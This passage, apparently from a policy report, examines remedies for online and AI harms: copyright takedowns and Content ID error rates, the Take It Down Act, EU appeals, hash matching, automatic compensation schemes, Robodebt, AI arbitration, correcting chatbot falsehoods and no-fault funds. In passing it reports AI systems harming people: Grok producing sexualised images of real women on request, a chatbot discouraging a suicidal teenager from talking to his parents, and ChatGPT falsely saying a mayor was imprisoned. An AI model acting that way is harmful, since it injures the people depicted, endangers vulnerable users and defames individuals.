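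The volume of takedown requests has grown enormously since 2013. By late 2025 copyright owners had reported roughly 15 billion links to Google's search engine. In 2025, 295,531 copyright owners used YouTube's public complaint form, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. YouTube's staff judged more than 6 per cent of the removal requests made through the form to be probable false claims of ownership. Users contested 9.9 per cent of the removals, sending about 267,000 counter-notices, which implies about 2.7 million removals.

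Of the counter-notices sent over removals in the second half of 2023, YouTube forwarded 21.4 per cent to the claimant and rejected 75.8 per cent, either because they lacked details the law requires or because they did not explain the user's right to the material. Users commonly mistake crediting the owner for having permission.

### Content ID

More than 99 per cent of YouTube's copyright enforcement goes through Content ID, an automated system that requires no notice. A copyright owner, such as a record company or film studio, supplies a reference file, and YouTube's software compares every upload with it. When the software finds a match, it follows the owner's standing instruction to block the video, track its audience or pay the owner its advertising revenue. In 2025 owners chose the revenue in over 90 per cent of claims. YouTube lets only 7,626 owners use the system, and 4,454 did so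 that year.

A user who disputes a claim appeals first to the owner who made it. The owner has 30 days to release the claim or insist on it. If the owner insists, the user can appeal, and the owner then has seven days to give way or send a formal removal request under the DMCA. After that, the user can send a counter-notice, and the owner has to take legal action to keep the video down. TorrentFreak gives the results for 2025:

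| Stage | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Automated claims | 2,502,941,368 |
| Claims that users disputed | 12,840,608 (0.51%) |
| Disputes that users won | 67.42% |
| Appeals that users won | 75% |
| Claims that reached the point where the owner had to sue | 10,698 |
| Lawsuits | Fewer than 1% of those |

Users therefore overturned about 8.7 million claims, or 0.35 per cent of the total. Some of these claims may have been sound, because a user also wins if the owner misses the deadline. The 99.5 per cent of claims that nobody disputed are a much larger source of uncertainty.

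Someone whose holiday video has 40 views has little reason to care who gets the advertising money. People who earn a living from their videos care more, but losing an appeal can lead to a formal removal and a "strike" against their channel, and three strikes can close it. *YouTube's Content ID Discourages Fair Use and Controls What We See Online*, a post on a white paper by the digital-rights group EFF, describes creators who give up revenue or re-edit lawful videos to protect their accounts. Users contest 9.9 per cent of removals requested through the public form, but only 0.51 per cent of Content ID claims. Part of this difference is because the form attracts more bogus complaints, but users also lose more when a video disappears.

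A better way to measure errors is to upload material whose legal status is known. For *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand private videos to YouTube. Its Content ID system claimed 45 per cent of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45 per cent of those it should have claimed. The researchers found that the matching technology was advanced, and blamed most of the errors on YouTube's rules about who may use it. Copyright trolls, who claim works they don't own, drove the wrongful claims, while independent labels' music often went unprotected.

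The 45 per cent is a share of the lawful videos, so the share of claims that are wrong depends on what people upload. If 90 of every 100 videos used protected music and ten did not, Content ID would claim about 50 of the 90 and four or five of the ten. About 8 per cent of its claims would then be wrong, more than 20 times the share that users overturned. Ordinary uploads differ from the test videos, so the true figure could be well above or below 8 per cent.

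One bad reference file can produce thousands of wrongful claims. A news channel once submitted Mars rover footage that NASA had released for anyone to use as a reference file, and Content ID then made claims on the channel's behalf against others who had used the footage, including NASA. When YouTube withdraws a bad file, it releases every claim based on that file.

### Fifty nude pictures on X

Until recently, American law gave people no comparable right to have intimate images of themselves removed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, tested how much this affected removal. They used AI to create 50 realistic nude pictures of people who do not exist and posted them on X. They reported 25 as copyright infringement and the other 25 under X's own policy against non-consensual nudity.

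X removed every picture in the copyright group within 25 hours and temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. After three weeks, it had not removed any of the others or taken action against their accounts. The gap between the two groups is far too large to be chance. But with only 25 reports, X could have been removing up to about 12 per cent of pictures like those in the second group and still have removed none of these by chance.

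The most likely explanation is that X risked damages if it ignored a copyright notice, while Section 230 protected it if it left up a nude picture that a user had posted. X's staff may also have found consent harder to judge than ownership, though they could hardly have verified who owned 25 pictures of invented people either.

Copyright is a poor substitute for a law on intimate images, because the copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it. A woman can use the DMCA over a selfie but often not over a picture that a friend took, and she has to give her name and address. Smaller sites also remove images much more slowly than X. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that web hosts removed only 4 per cent of reported links to intimate images within 48 hours. For images that were not made commercially, people most often reported smaller websites.

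### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. It also gave platforms a year to set up a removal process. This requirement applies to public websites and apps that mainly host user posts, and to sites that regularly publish such images. It doesn't apply to email, internet access providers or sites that mainly publish their own material.

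Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* lists what a request must contain: a signature, enough information to find the picture, a good-faith statement that the person did not consent, and contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The person pictured doesn't need to own the copyright.

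But a picture counts as intimate only if it shows nudity, sexual acts or sexual fluids. Many of the pictures requested from Grok would probably fall outside this definition. In Fontana and colleagues' sample, 42.2 per cent of the confirmed requests were to remove clothing or show more of the body, sometimes only by opening a shirt, and more than half were for a sexualised outfit, such as a bunny suit or a maid's costume. A woman may find a picture of herself in such an outfit just as humiliating, but the 48-hour rule covers it only if it also shows nudity or sex.

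The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. It began enforcing the removal duty on 19 May 2026. According to Newsroom America, warning letters to a dozen websites were reported the next day. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes a check of 16 platforms in the week before the deadline. All but Apple had some way to report a fake nude, though some forms were hard to find and Bluesky's appeared to require an account.

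Having a reporting form is weak evidence that a platform removes reported images, since X had one in 2024 when it ignored 25 reports. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), published in September, explains how to complain about a platform that misses the deadline. Few figures exist on how often platforms meet the deadline. Complaints alone cannot provide them, because they leave out the requests that platforms handled properly and the victims who gave up. Platforms record when each request arrives and when they act on it, so the FTC could order them to report both.

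There is some evidence on the law's criminal provisions. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three forums around the time the bill passed and MrDeepfakes, a notorious site, shut down. They compared the forums' sections for fake pornography with those for other pornography. Sharing of fakes and requests for them rose on all three forums, though this may be because MrDeepfakes' users moved there. Platforms did not yet have to remove anything, so the study cannot show whether the 48-hour rule works.

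The Act has no counter-notice process. Platforms are not liable for removing a lawful picture in good faith but risk a penalty for keeping an unlawful one, so the incentives favor removal even more than under the DMCA. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that this encourages platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never." She fears that people will use false reports against sex workers, transgender people and political speech. She also expects uneven enforcement, with little risk for platforms close to the administration, particularly X.

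If the law copied the DMCA's counter-notice, the person who posted a nude picture could get it restored after two weeks unless the woman in it went to court, which few victims could afford. Perhaps few users would send counter-notices anyway, judging by the copyright samples. A quick review by someone independent of the platform would protect lawful posts without making the victim sue.

### Appeals in the European Union

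The European Union's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest platforms to explain why they removed a post and to give the user at least six months to complain, free of charge. Someone whose request to remove a picture was refused can complain too. Platforms may not use software alone to decide these complaints. According to European Commission figures, users challenged about 165 million decisions in roughly the first two years, and platforms reversed about 50 million of them, or 30 per cent.

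Anyone who is still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. The platform normally pays the fee, whoever wins, and the user pays little or nothing. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, according to the Commission, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, had issued about 1,500 decisions by August 2025 and ruled against the platform in more than three-quarters of them. Many of these were default rulings, issued when the platform fails to hand over the material.

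As with veterans' appeals, these percentages do not show how often platforms are wrong overall. The numbers are also tiny compared with the tens of millions of complaints that platforms handle every six months. Platforms don't have to obey the dispute bodies, which can take 90 days, or longer in complex cases. That delay may be tolerable for a user who wants a lawful post restored, but it is far too slow for a woman who wants a picture removed, since Li and colleagues note that online posts peak within about 30 hours.

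### Recognising copies

A victim who gets a picture removed from one site may find it on another the next day. Hash matching spares her from reporting every copy. With StopNCII, a free service run by the British charity SWGfL, an adult selects an intimate picture on their own phone or computer. Software on the device turns the picture into a hash, a short digital fingerprint, and sends only the hash to StopNCII. Participating platforms check the pictures on their services against the hash and review any match. A woman whose former partner threatens to publish a picture can therefore submit its hash before he publishes it.

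A common type of hash records the broad pattern of light and dark in a picture as 256 ones and zeros. Platforms typically treat two pictures as the same if their hashes differ in about 31 digits or fewer. Shrinking or compressing a picture usually changes only a few digits. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 on average, so false matches are very rare. Heavier changes can defeat the system, and Li and her co-authors warn that people can edit a picture and upload it again.

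A hash doesn't show whether the person pictured consented. Someone could submit the hash of a politician's embarrassing but lawful photograph, much as the news channel supplied NASA's footage to Content ID. The platform's review should catch this, but only if staff look at the picture before blocking it.

In Britain, Ofcom's online safety codes already called on many services to use hash matching to detect images of child sexual abuse, and Ofcom has now extended this to intimate images of adults. Ofcom (2026) warned on 9 September that companies had only weeks left to put measures in place against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Hash matching moves much of the work from victims to platforms, though someone still has to identify the first copy of an image.

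### New pictures, private chats and wrong answers

With generative AI, a user can replace a blocked picture in seconds with one that has a different pose, outfit or background. The new picture's hash may be as far from the original's as an unrelated photograph's would be, so the platform will not recognise it. If a user makes 20 such pictures of the same woman, she has to find each one and may need to report or hash it separately. Loosening the matching threshold would not solve this, because the system would start to match lawful photographs of other people long before it caught the new pictures.

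Making and posting a fake picture used to take several steps: find a tool, upload a photograph, generate the picture in private and then post it somewhere. A platform could check the picture at the last step. Fontana and colleagues point out that Grok combined these steps, because its reply to a request was itself a public post. Even a perfect 48-hour takedown system would act only after people had seen the picture.

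Fontana and her co-authors did find one way to make takedown more effective. The 1,526 confirmed cases in their sample came from 839 users, and nine of those users accounted for 20.3 per cent of the cases, or about 34 pictures each. The DMCA requires platforms to bar repeat infringers. A similar rule for intimate images could prevent more harm than removing pictures one at a time, though a banned user can open a new account.

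Platforms have less control over pictures that people make on their own computers. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) identified 24,105 sexual fakes on the anonymous forum 4chan. People who were not celebrities made up 55.8 per cent of the targets, compared with 4.7 per cent in earlier studies. Stable Diffusion, a family of freely downloadable models, produced 42.7 per cent of the images, and Wan, another such family, produced 66.5 per cent of the videos. A victim can ask a website to remove such a picture, but no company runs the program that made it, so she can't ask anyone to stop the next one. She also can't report fakes she never sees, and Indicator notes that many circulate in private groups, in messages that soon disappear.

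With other kinds of AI harm, there is often nothing to take down. A chatbot that discourages a suicidal teenager from talking to his parents does so in a private conversation. Nobody else can report it, and deleting it afterwards would only destroy evidence. A biased hiring program leaves a score in an employer's files, and the applicant has probably never seen that score.

A wrong answer about a refund has usually done its damage by the time the user discovers the mistake. If the company treated the user's complaint as a report of a fault, it could correct the answer for later customers, but those who had already missed the refund deadline would still be out of pocket.

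## When can compensation be paid automatically?

A customer who misses a refund deadline because of a chatbot's wrong answer may never complain, but the company's records may show that it owes her money. An automated remedy is a payment, removal or correction triggered by data, without anyone deciding the individual case. In the simplest version, a measurable event leads to a fixed payment, so the victim doesn't have to notice the loss, make a claim or prove anything.

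In the earlier example of a $2,000 loss, the company paid for only 2.5 per cent of the harm because so few victims claimed and won. If it used its data to identify 80 per cent of the harms and paid the average loss for each one, it would pay for 80 per cent of the total harm, far above the 28 per cent at which the safety fix became worthwhile. But a fixed payment gives some people too much and others too little.

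### Broadband faults

Before Britain had automatic payments for broadband and landline faults, few customers received compensation. Ofcom (2017) counted 7.2 million late repairs, missed appointments and late installations a year. Companies paid compensation in 1.1 million of these cases (15 per cent), for a total of £16.3 million, or about £15 per paid case.

In April 2019 the largest providers began paying without waiting for a claim, under a voluntary scheme that Ofcom oversees. Ofcom's *Automatic compensation* gives the current sums:

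| Event | Payment |
|---|---|
| The service is still down two full working days after the customer reports it | £10.34 a day |
| An engineer misses an appointment, or the provider cancels with less than 24 hours' notice | £32.31 |
| A new service starts late | £6.46 a day |

The provider normally credits the customer's bill within 30 days. It has to pay even if a storm or a strike caused the fault, but not if the customer caused it. Customers still have to report a loss of service, but most people notice when their internet stops working.

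Ofcom chose these three problems because companies could define and measure them clearly, according to its *Improving compensation for landline and broadband customers* (2020). The sums reflect the average harm, so someone who was on holiday gets as much as someone who works from home. A customer who can prove a larger loss may still seek more under general consumer law.

Five companies paid £20.7 million in the second half of 2019. Ofcom had estimated that all providers together paid £8 million every six months before automatic compensation began. Payments reached £67 million in 2023 and £63 million in 2024, when the scheme covered 91 per cent of broadband customers, according to Ofcom's *Telecoms companies up their game on complaint handling* (2025). The 2024 total is almost four times the old annual total, but less than half of the £142 million that TelecomTV's *Automatic compensation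 for broadband and landline users* (2017) gives as Ofcom's forecast.

It is less clear that the payments made companies more reliable. Ofcom says the drop in 2024 shows that less was going wrong. But according to the same report, providers delivered 73 per cent of orders by the agreed date, down from 80 per cent the year before.

### Refunds for bank-transfer fraud

A broadband company knows when its engineer has missed an appointment, but a bank can't easily tell a fraudulent transfer from an ordinary one. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a criminal tricks someone into sending money, for instance by posing as their builder. British consumers lost £460 million this way in 2023, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned.

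Since 7 October 2024, UK banks have had to refund customers who are tricked into sending money to a scammer, and the bank that received the money has had to pay half the cost. The victim doesn't need to show that either bank did anything wrong. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Authorised push payment (APP) scams* (2024) sets out the limits. The maximum refund is £85,000, banks may deduct up to £100, and victims have 13 months to claim. The rule excludes international payments, transfers to an account the victim controls and disputes with a genuine seller. Banks can also refuse customers who were grossly negligent, unless a vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves.

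This compensation is only partly automatic, because victims have to claim and banks assess each case. But nobody has to argue about whether the bank was at fault, which saves a lot of time. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that banks closed 82 per cent of claims within five business days.

Frontier found that refunds rose from 54 per cent of losses before the rule to 65 per cent afterwards. The regulator puts the figure at 88 per cent, or £316 million over 18 months, because it leaves out claims that banks judged ineligible. Only 301,500 of about 438,300 claims were in scope. Neither percentage includes people who never reported their loss, and in a January 2025 survey only half of victims had sought a refund.

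The rule was also meant to give banks a reason to stop fraud. Losses fell by about 21 per cent, or £73 million a year. For every £1 million transferred, they fell from £181 to £116, according to the slides for Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026). The five firms that had received the most fraud for their size cut it by between 52 and 94 per cent, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23 per cent at most.

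Frontier treats that pattern as a sign that the rule worked. The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks because firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway, and because the rule covered every firm at once, leaving no comparison group. Interviews with the banks are more persuasive, since several said the prospect of paying had led them to invest in prevention or to invest sooner.

Some of the fraud probably moved elsewhere. Losses to international scams, which the rule doesn't cover, rose by £39 million a year between 2023 and 2025. If the rule caused the whole increase, the real saving was about £34 million a year, less than the £44 million to £56 million that banks spent on prevention and administration. Frontier considers its estimate of a £17 million to £29 million net benefit cautious, because fraud would have grown without the rule.

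The results still bear on Ball's objection that AI developers should not pay for their customers' misuse. A bank that receives stolen money doesn't commit the scam any more than a telephone company does, and receiving banks generally used to pay nothing. Once they had to pay half of the compensation, they looked harder for criminals' accounts.

### Robodebt

Australia used automation to collect money from people instead of paying them. From July 2015 to November 2019, a system called Robodebt searched for people who had received too much in benefits. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's data covered longer periods. The system therefore spread each person's income evenly over the fortnights in those periods and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time, as the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*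 (2021) explains.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, lost her job, and truthfully reported no income during the next six months on benefits. The system would average her A$26,000 over the year, to A$1,000 a fortnight, and calculate that she had failed to report A$13,000 while on benefits. Averaging is accurate only for people with a steady income, and people on benefits often have casual or seasonal work. If someone didn't supply better information, the government treated the average as their actual income.

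Through Robodebt, the Australian government wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. During the class action, it admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that relied on income averaging. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the inquiry's finding that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

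The government promised to cancel the debts, refund the money and pay another A$112 million. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, the victims' lawyers appealed. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that in June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million, plus up to A$73.5 million in costs. Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, puts the total cost at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure appears to include all the cancelled debts, many of which the government never collected. With those legal costs, the two settlements come to about A$660 million, which is 88 per cent of what the government collected through Robodebt.

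The government had created the debts automatically, but victims had to register for the new compensation. About 125,000 of an estimated 450,000 did. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of robodebt* (2025) puts Australia's other unlawful welfare debts at A$4.31 billion, affecting almost three million people.

A broadband company owes money for the missed appointment itself, whereas Robodebt used average income to guess what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. Different people also paid for the mistakes. A false record of a missed appointment costs the company £32, while Robodebt took an average of almost A$2,000 from people who often could not afford it.

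### Letting AI decide the claim

Simple rules work on dates and sums, but many claims depend on documents that somebody has to read. An AI system could read them, compare them with the rules and either decide the claim or draft a decision for a person to check.

The American Arbitration Association, a large private provider of arbitration, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that need no live hearing. Hahn Loeser's *AAA-ICDR® Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution* reports that the association trained it on more than 1,500 past awards, and raises the question of who won those cases and whether the system will favour the same side. The AI summarises the claims and evidence, and the parties can correct its summaries before it drafts an award (Mayer Brown, 2025). A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, revises it if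 necessary and issues the award.

A one-page description of the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator (AAA-ICDR, 2025) advertises forecast savings of more than 35 per cent. The system had not yet issued an award by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* points out that both parties have to choose the system. A company that gains from delay has little reason to agree to it.

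Experiments give some idea of how AI judges differ from human ones. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court. Sympathy influenced the judges' decisions but precedent did not, and the reverse was true of GPT-4o. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), they tested GPT-5 on a car-accident case that 61 federal judges had decided. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, compared with 52 per cent of the time for the judges.

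Some of those judges may have been using discretion that the law allowed, so the 52 per cent figure doesn't measure only their mistakes. But consistency is valuable in routine claims, because a disability applicant's chances can depend heavily on which judge hears the case. Both experiments supplied the facts, so they didn't test whether an AI system can spot a forged receipt or a false story, which is much of the work in deciding claims.

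Human review limits the savings. If someone spent ten minutes on each draft, a million claims would keep 83 people busy for a year. At $60 an hour, each check would cost $10. If c is the cost of a check, A the payment and f the share of claims that are invalid, a check that catches every invalid claim saves money only when:

f × A > c

Having a person review every claim for a $25 refund would save money only if more than 40 per cent of the claims were invalid. It would be cheaper to let the software approve small claims alone and have a person check only its refusals and a random sample of its approvals. This would also avoid Robodebt's worst feature, because the software could not take money from anyone or deny a claim without a person's agreement.

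### Which AI failures have a clean trigger?

Billing errors are the easiest case, because the payment record shows both the mistake and the loss. A company could also refund a paid task that its system never finished, such as a video that failed halfway through. Poor quality is harder to compensate automatically, because the records look the same whether a customer is disappointed with a finished video or just wants it for free.

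If a chatbot gave a refund deadline that was too late, the chat logs and the shop's records of refused refunds could trigger payment, just as they could support a claims facility. If the date was too early, customers who gave up on a refund would have no refusal on record. The shop could still pay everyone who was given that date, including some who never wanted a refund, or write to them and offer more time.

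A hiring program that passes fewer women than men should trigger an investigation, but the gap alone does not prove bias, because the male and female applicants may have differed. Software can detect nudity in a sexualised picture but not a lack of consent, so it could block the picture automatically but could not determine who deserved payment.

Psychological injury has no clear event that could trigger automatic payment. Paying $1,000 to every ChatGPT user whose conversations show signs of suicidal planning would cost about $1.8 billion a week, based on OpenAI's published rate of such conversations, and most of the money would go to people whom the chatbot had not harmed. It would also reward people for typing that they were suicidal. Psychological harm also takes much longer to assess than lost money, as Robodebt shows. The government had refunded about A$708 million by the time of the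 2021 settlement, but people who want an individual assessment under the new settlement will wait until at least mid-2028.

### Correcting a false statement

When a chatbot says something false about a person, a correction may matter more to them than money. But a language model stores what it has learned across billions of numbers, called weights, and generates each answer anew, so the company can't correct the error just by editing a file about that person.

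The crudest solution is to block the model from writing a person's name. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had helped expose bribery. ChatGPT had wrongly said that he was imprisoned for it. Blocking a name also stops true statements about the person, and it affects everyone else with the same name.

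A company can instead keep a list of verified corrections and add the relevant one to the model's instructions whenever the person's name comes up. This can take effect within minutes for every user. It may fail if the user describes the person without naming them, and the model can still ignore or misread the correction.

Researchers can also change the weights themselves. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues treated part of a model as a table of numbers, W, that turns a pattern for a subject, k, into a pattern for a fact, v. They calculated a new table, W′, so that:

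W′k = v′

Here v′ represents the corrected fact, and the method changes the table's other outputs as little as possible. The difficulty is that correcting one fact should also change the facts that depend on it. If an edit removes a false conviction, the model should also stop saying that the person went to prison. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2024) found that editing methods often failed to carry a change through to related facts. Giving the model the new fact in its instructions worked better.

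So a company can make a false statement much rarer on its own service, but it can't promise that the statement will never return. It also can't correct copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

Someone must also establish that the statement is false. If a complaint alone triggered a correction, a politician could erase a true report of corruption. Automatic correction is safest when an official record shows that the statement is false, as a copy of the lawsuit would have in Mark Walters's case. The company could then search its logs and send the correction to everyone who had received the false statement.

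### Gaming, privacy and control of the logs

Automatic payments attract people who can cause the event that triggers them. If users received more for a failed task than they had paid for it, they would submit impossible tasks. Refunding only the price removes most of the profit, and requiring a real purchase would stop someone from collecting $25 each time they got a chatbot to give a wrong answer. Banks rejected only 0.2 per cent of fraud claims on the grounds that the customer had invented the scam, though a few told Frontier that they suspected more invented claims than they could prove.

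Companies can also find ways to avoid paying compensation. A broadband provider can avoid the £32.31 payment by cancelling an appointment 25 hours ahead, or promise a later start date so that it is never late. Exceptions give companies another way to refuse payment. One bank rejected over a quarter of its fraud claims because the customer had been careless, while others never used that exception. An AI company would have a similar reason to record a failed task as finished.

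The records create a privacy problem. Finding everyone who received a false answer means searching private conversations, perhaps years later, and keeping them that long increases the damage a leak would do. The company could run the search itself and disclose only the names and sums needed for payment. Or it could give each user a digitally signed copy as proof of what the chatbot wrote, then delete its own. But then users would have to notice the error and come forward, which automatic payment is supposed to make unnecessary.

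The company that owes the money usually also keeps the logs, which can leave people unpaid even when no one is dishonest. Ofcom found that Openreach, which runs much of Britain's broadband network, had not always told providers when a customer qualified. The Payment Systems Regulator relies on figures from the victims' banks and has no data from the receiving banks to check them against.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia publish the rules behind automated government decisions, give people a clear way to seek review, and consider having a body audit the systems. An auditor of AI companies could also test the payments directly by opening ordinary accounts, buying tasks it knows will fail, and counting how many refunds arrive.

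## Would a no-fault fund suit AI harms?

Automatic payment works when a company's records show both the mistake and the loss. A health injury usually requires a person to examine the evidence. A no-fault fund is a standing fund that pays for a defined injury without proof that anyone was careless, so that person has less to decide. Victims get quicker and surer payment, but they accept lower sums and give up some or all of their right to sue. Companies pay in regularly and face fewer lawsuits. A no-fault fund can cover a product that is still on sale, unlike the September 11th fund, which Congress created after the attacks, and the asbestos trusts, which came out of bankruptcies.

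### The American vaccine programme

In the late 1970s and 1980s, many American families sued over injuries they blamed on childhood vaccines. Some manufacturers left the market and the rest raised their prices, according to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), a briefing from the health-policy research organisation KFF. Fearing shortages, Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986.

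The money comes from a $0.75 tax on each dose of a covered vaccine. Under the procedure described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026), an injured person files a petition against the health secretary, not the manufacturer. Government medical staff review the records, and one of eight special masters, who work much like judges, decides the case without a jury.

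The programme's main shortcut is a table of injuries and time limits. It links the tetanus vaccine, for example, to a severe allergic reaction within four hours. If the injury and timing match the table, the law presumes the vaccine caused the injury unless the government proves otherwise. People with other injuries have to offer a plausible medical theory, a logical chain of cause and effect, and suitable timing. That is still easier than a lawsuit, because they don't have to show that the manufacturer did anything wrong.

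Awards cover medical care, lost earnings, and pain and suffering, but never punitive damages. The award for a death is $250,000, which Congress set in the 1980s and has never raised for inflation. The programme also pays reasonable lawyers' fees, usually even when the petitioner loses, and lawyers may not take a share of the award. As a result, people with modest injuries can find a lawyer, which they often can't do in ordinary tort cases.

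Anyone who wants more than $1,000 from a manufacturer must go through the programme first. A petitioner can reject its decision and sue, or withdraw if there is no decision after 240 days, but the law bars most claims over unavoidable side effects.

By August 2026, the programme had decided 26,670 petitions and paid 13,310 of them, about half, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the health agency that helps run it. The success rate has risen sharply, to 80 per cent in fiscal 2025, and KFF suggests this is partly because the table has covered shoulder injuries from injections since 2017. About 60 per cent of compensation comes from settlements in which the government has not accepted that the vaccine caused the injury.

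Congress wanted decisions within 240 days, but the average case takes two to three years. The eight special masters disposed of about 1,300 petitions in fiscal 2025, or about 163 each. At that pace, half a million AI claims a year would require more than 3,000 special masters.

The programme has also become less efficient as its cases have become smaller. The average award fell from about $1 million in fiscal 2010 to $138,000 in fiscal 2025, while each case still needed a lawyer. Since 1989, petitioners have received 89 per cent of what the programme paid out, and lawyers the rest. In fiscal 2025 the petitioners' share was 69 per cent, below the 85 per cent that Ball cites in comparing the programme with tort law. The 89 and 69 per cent figures don't count the cost of the special masters and government staff.

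A table doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. In *Gamboa-Avila v. HHS* (2026), a federal appeals court noted that special masters appeared to have reached "inconsistent results on identical facts" in cases about a pneumococcal vaccine. The court suggested common procedures for related cases.

### Who controls the table?

The health secretary can add injuries to the table or remove them, after expert review and public comment. The current secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has called the programme corrupt and argued that it should cover autism. No credible evidence links vaccines to autism, and the special masters rejected the link after hearing test cases in the 2000s. KFF reports that advocates linked to Kennedy want to add up to 300 conditions to the table, and that critics fear a common condition such as autism could bankrupt the fund. The fund held $4.66 billion in September 2025.

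Kennedy has also removed at least four of the nine members of the panel that advises on the programme, according to STAT's *RFK Jr. is moving to remake a little-known vaccine panel*. In October 2026, his department announced a new clinic for vaccine injuries, an updated monitoring system and reimbursements for doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). An AI table would be open to the same pressure from companies trying to shorten it and campaigners trying to lengthen it.

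Covid vaccines come under a separate emergency programme that shows how badly a fund can treat claimants. It has no injury table for these vaccines, pays no lawyers' fees and allows no appeal to a court. By June 2026, officials had decided 8,004 claims across all emergency products and found 149 eligible, or 1.9 per cent, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Many of the rejected claims may have been weak, but most of those claimants cannot sue the manufacturer either.

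### New Zealand and workers' compensation

New Zealand has applied the no-fault bargain to almost every accident since 1974. The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), a public body, pays for treatment and up to 80 per cent of lost earnings, whoever was to blame. In return, people give up the right to sue for personal injury except in rare cases of reckless conduct, as the Commonwealth Fund's *No-Fault Compensation in New Zealand* explains.

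The scheme accepts most claims quickly. ACC's *Injury claim statistics* reports that the scheme accepted 2.1 million claims in 2025, 65 per cent of them within a minute. Most were for simple injuries that needed only treatment. Complicated claims, such as those over medical treatment or mental injury at work, made up 2.5 per cent of the total and took 39 days on average.

A fast scheme does not ensure that people claim. Researchers who checked hospital records in one region found about 30 potentially compensable treatment injuries for every successful claim. Even so, ACC's *Annual report 2025* (2025) shows that payments more than doubled in ten years and that the scheme's reserves were NZ$13.8 billion in deficit, partly because court rulings had widened what it covers.

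Employers pay for work injuries through a levy, and larger employers pay according to their claims record. ACC's *Experience Rating* explains that a good record can halve a firm's levy and a bad one can double it. A firm with a basic levy of NZ$100,000 might pay from NZ$50,000 to NZ$200,000, plus a small charge for running the system. Recent claims count more than older ones.

American workers' compensation works similarly. Since the 1910s, injured workers have received medical care and usually about two-thirds of their lost wages, and in return they cannot sue their employer for negligence. Insurers adjust a larger employer's premium to its claims record, but small firms have too few accidents for their record to be a reliable measure of their risk.

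### Do no-fault schemes make companies careless?

Someone who no longer fears a lawsuit may take less care, and some evidence supports this. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia estimated in 2004 that no-fault car insurance raised traffic deaths by several per cent in American states that limited lawsuits, but David Loughran, an economist at the RAND research institute, found no such effect in 2001. Drivers also risk their own lives in a crash, so their behaviour is a poor guide to that of companies that injure only other people.

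Workers' compensation is a more encouraging precedent. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1990 that deaths at work would be up to a third higher without it. Before it existed, injured workers often lost in court, so a no-fault scheme could make employers pay for more of the harm than negligence law had. A no-fault fund could do the same with AI companies, because so few of their victims now sue. But Price Fishback found that deaths in coal mines rose when American states introduced workers' compensation. One explanation is that managers could not easily watch miners underground, so charging the employer did little to change how the miners worked.

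New Zealand's record is also mixed. By 2006, its scheme had not yet substantially improved patient safety, according to the study that the Commonwealth Fund summarises. In April 2026, ACC ended a no-claims discount for small businesses and the self-employed because it had not improved safety as expected. A yearly discount offers little to a firm that expects an accident once in twenty years, but a large AI service produces enough failures to measure every week.

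### A levy of two cents

The earlier worked example has a billion uses a week, or 52 billion a year. One use in 100,000 causes a $2,000 loss, which makes 520,000 harms a year. Paying for all of them would cost $1.04 billion, or 2 cents a use, before administrative costs.

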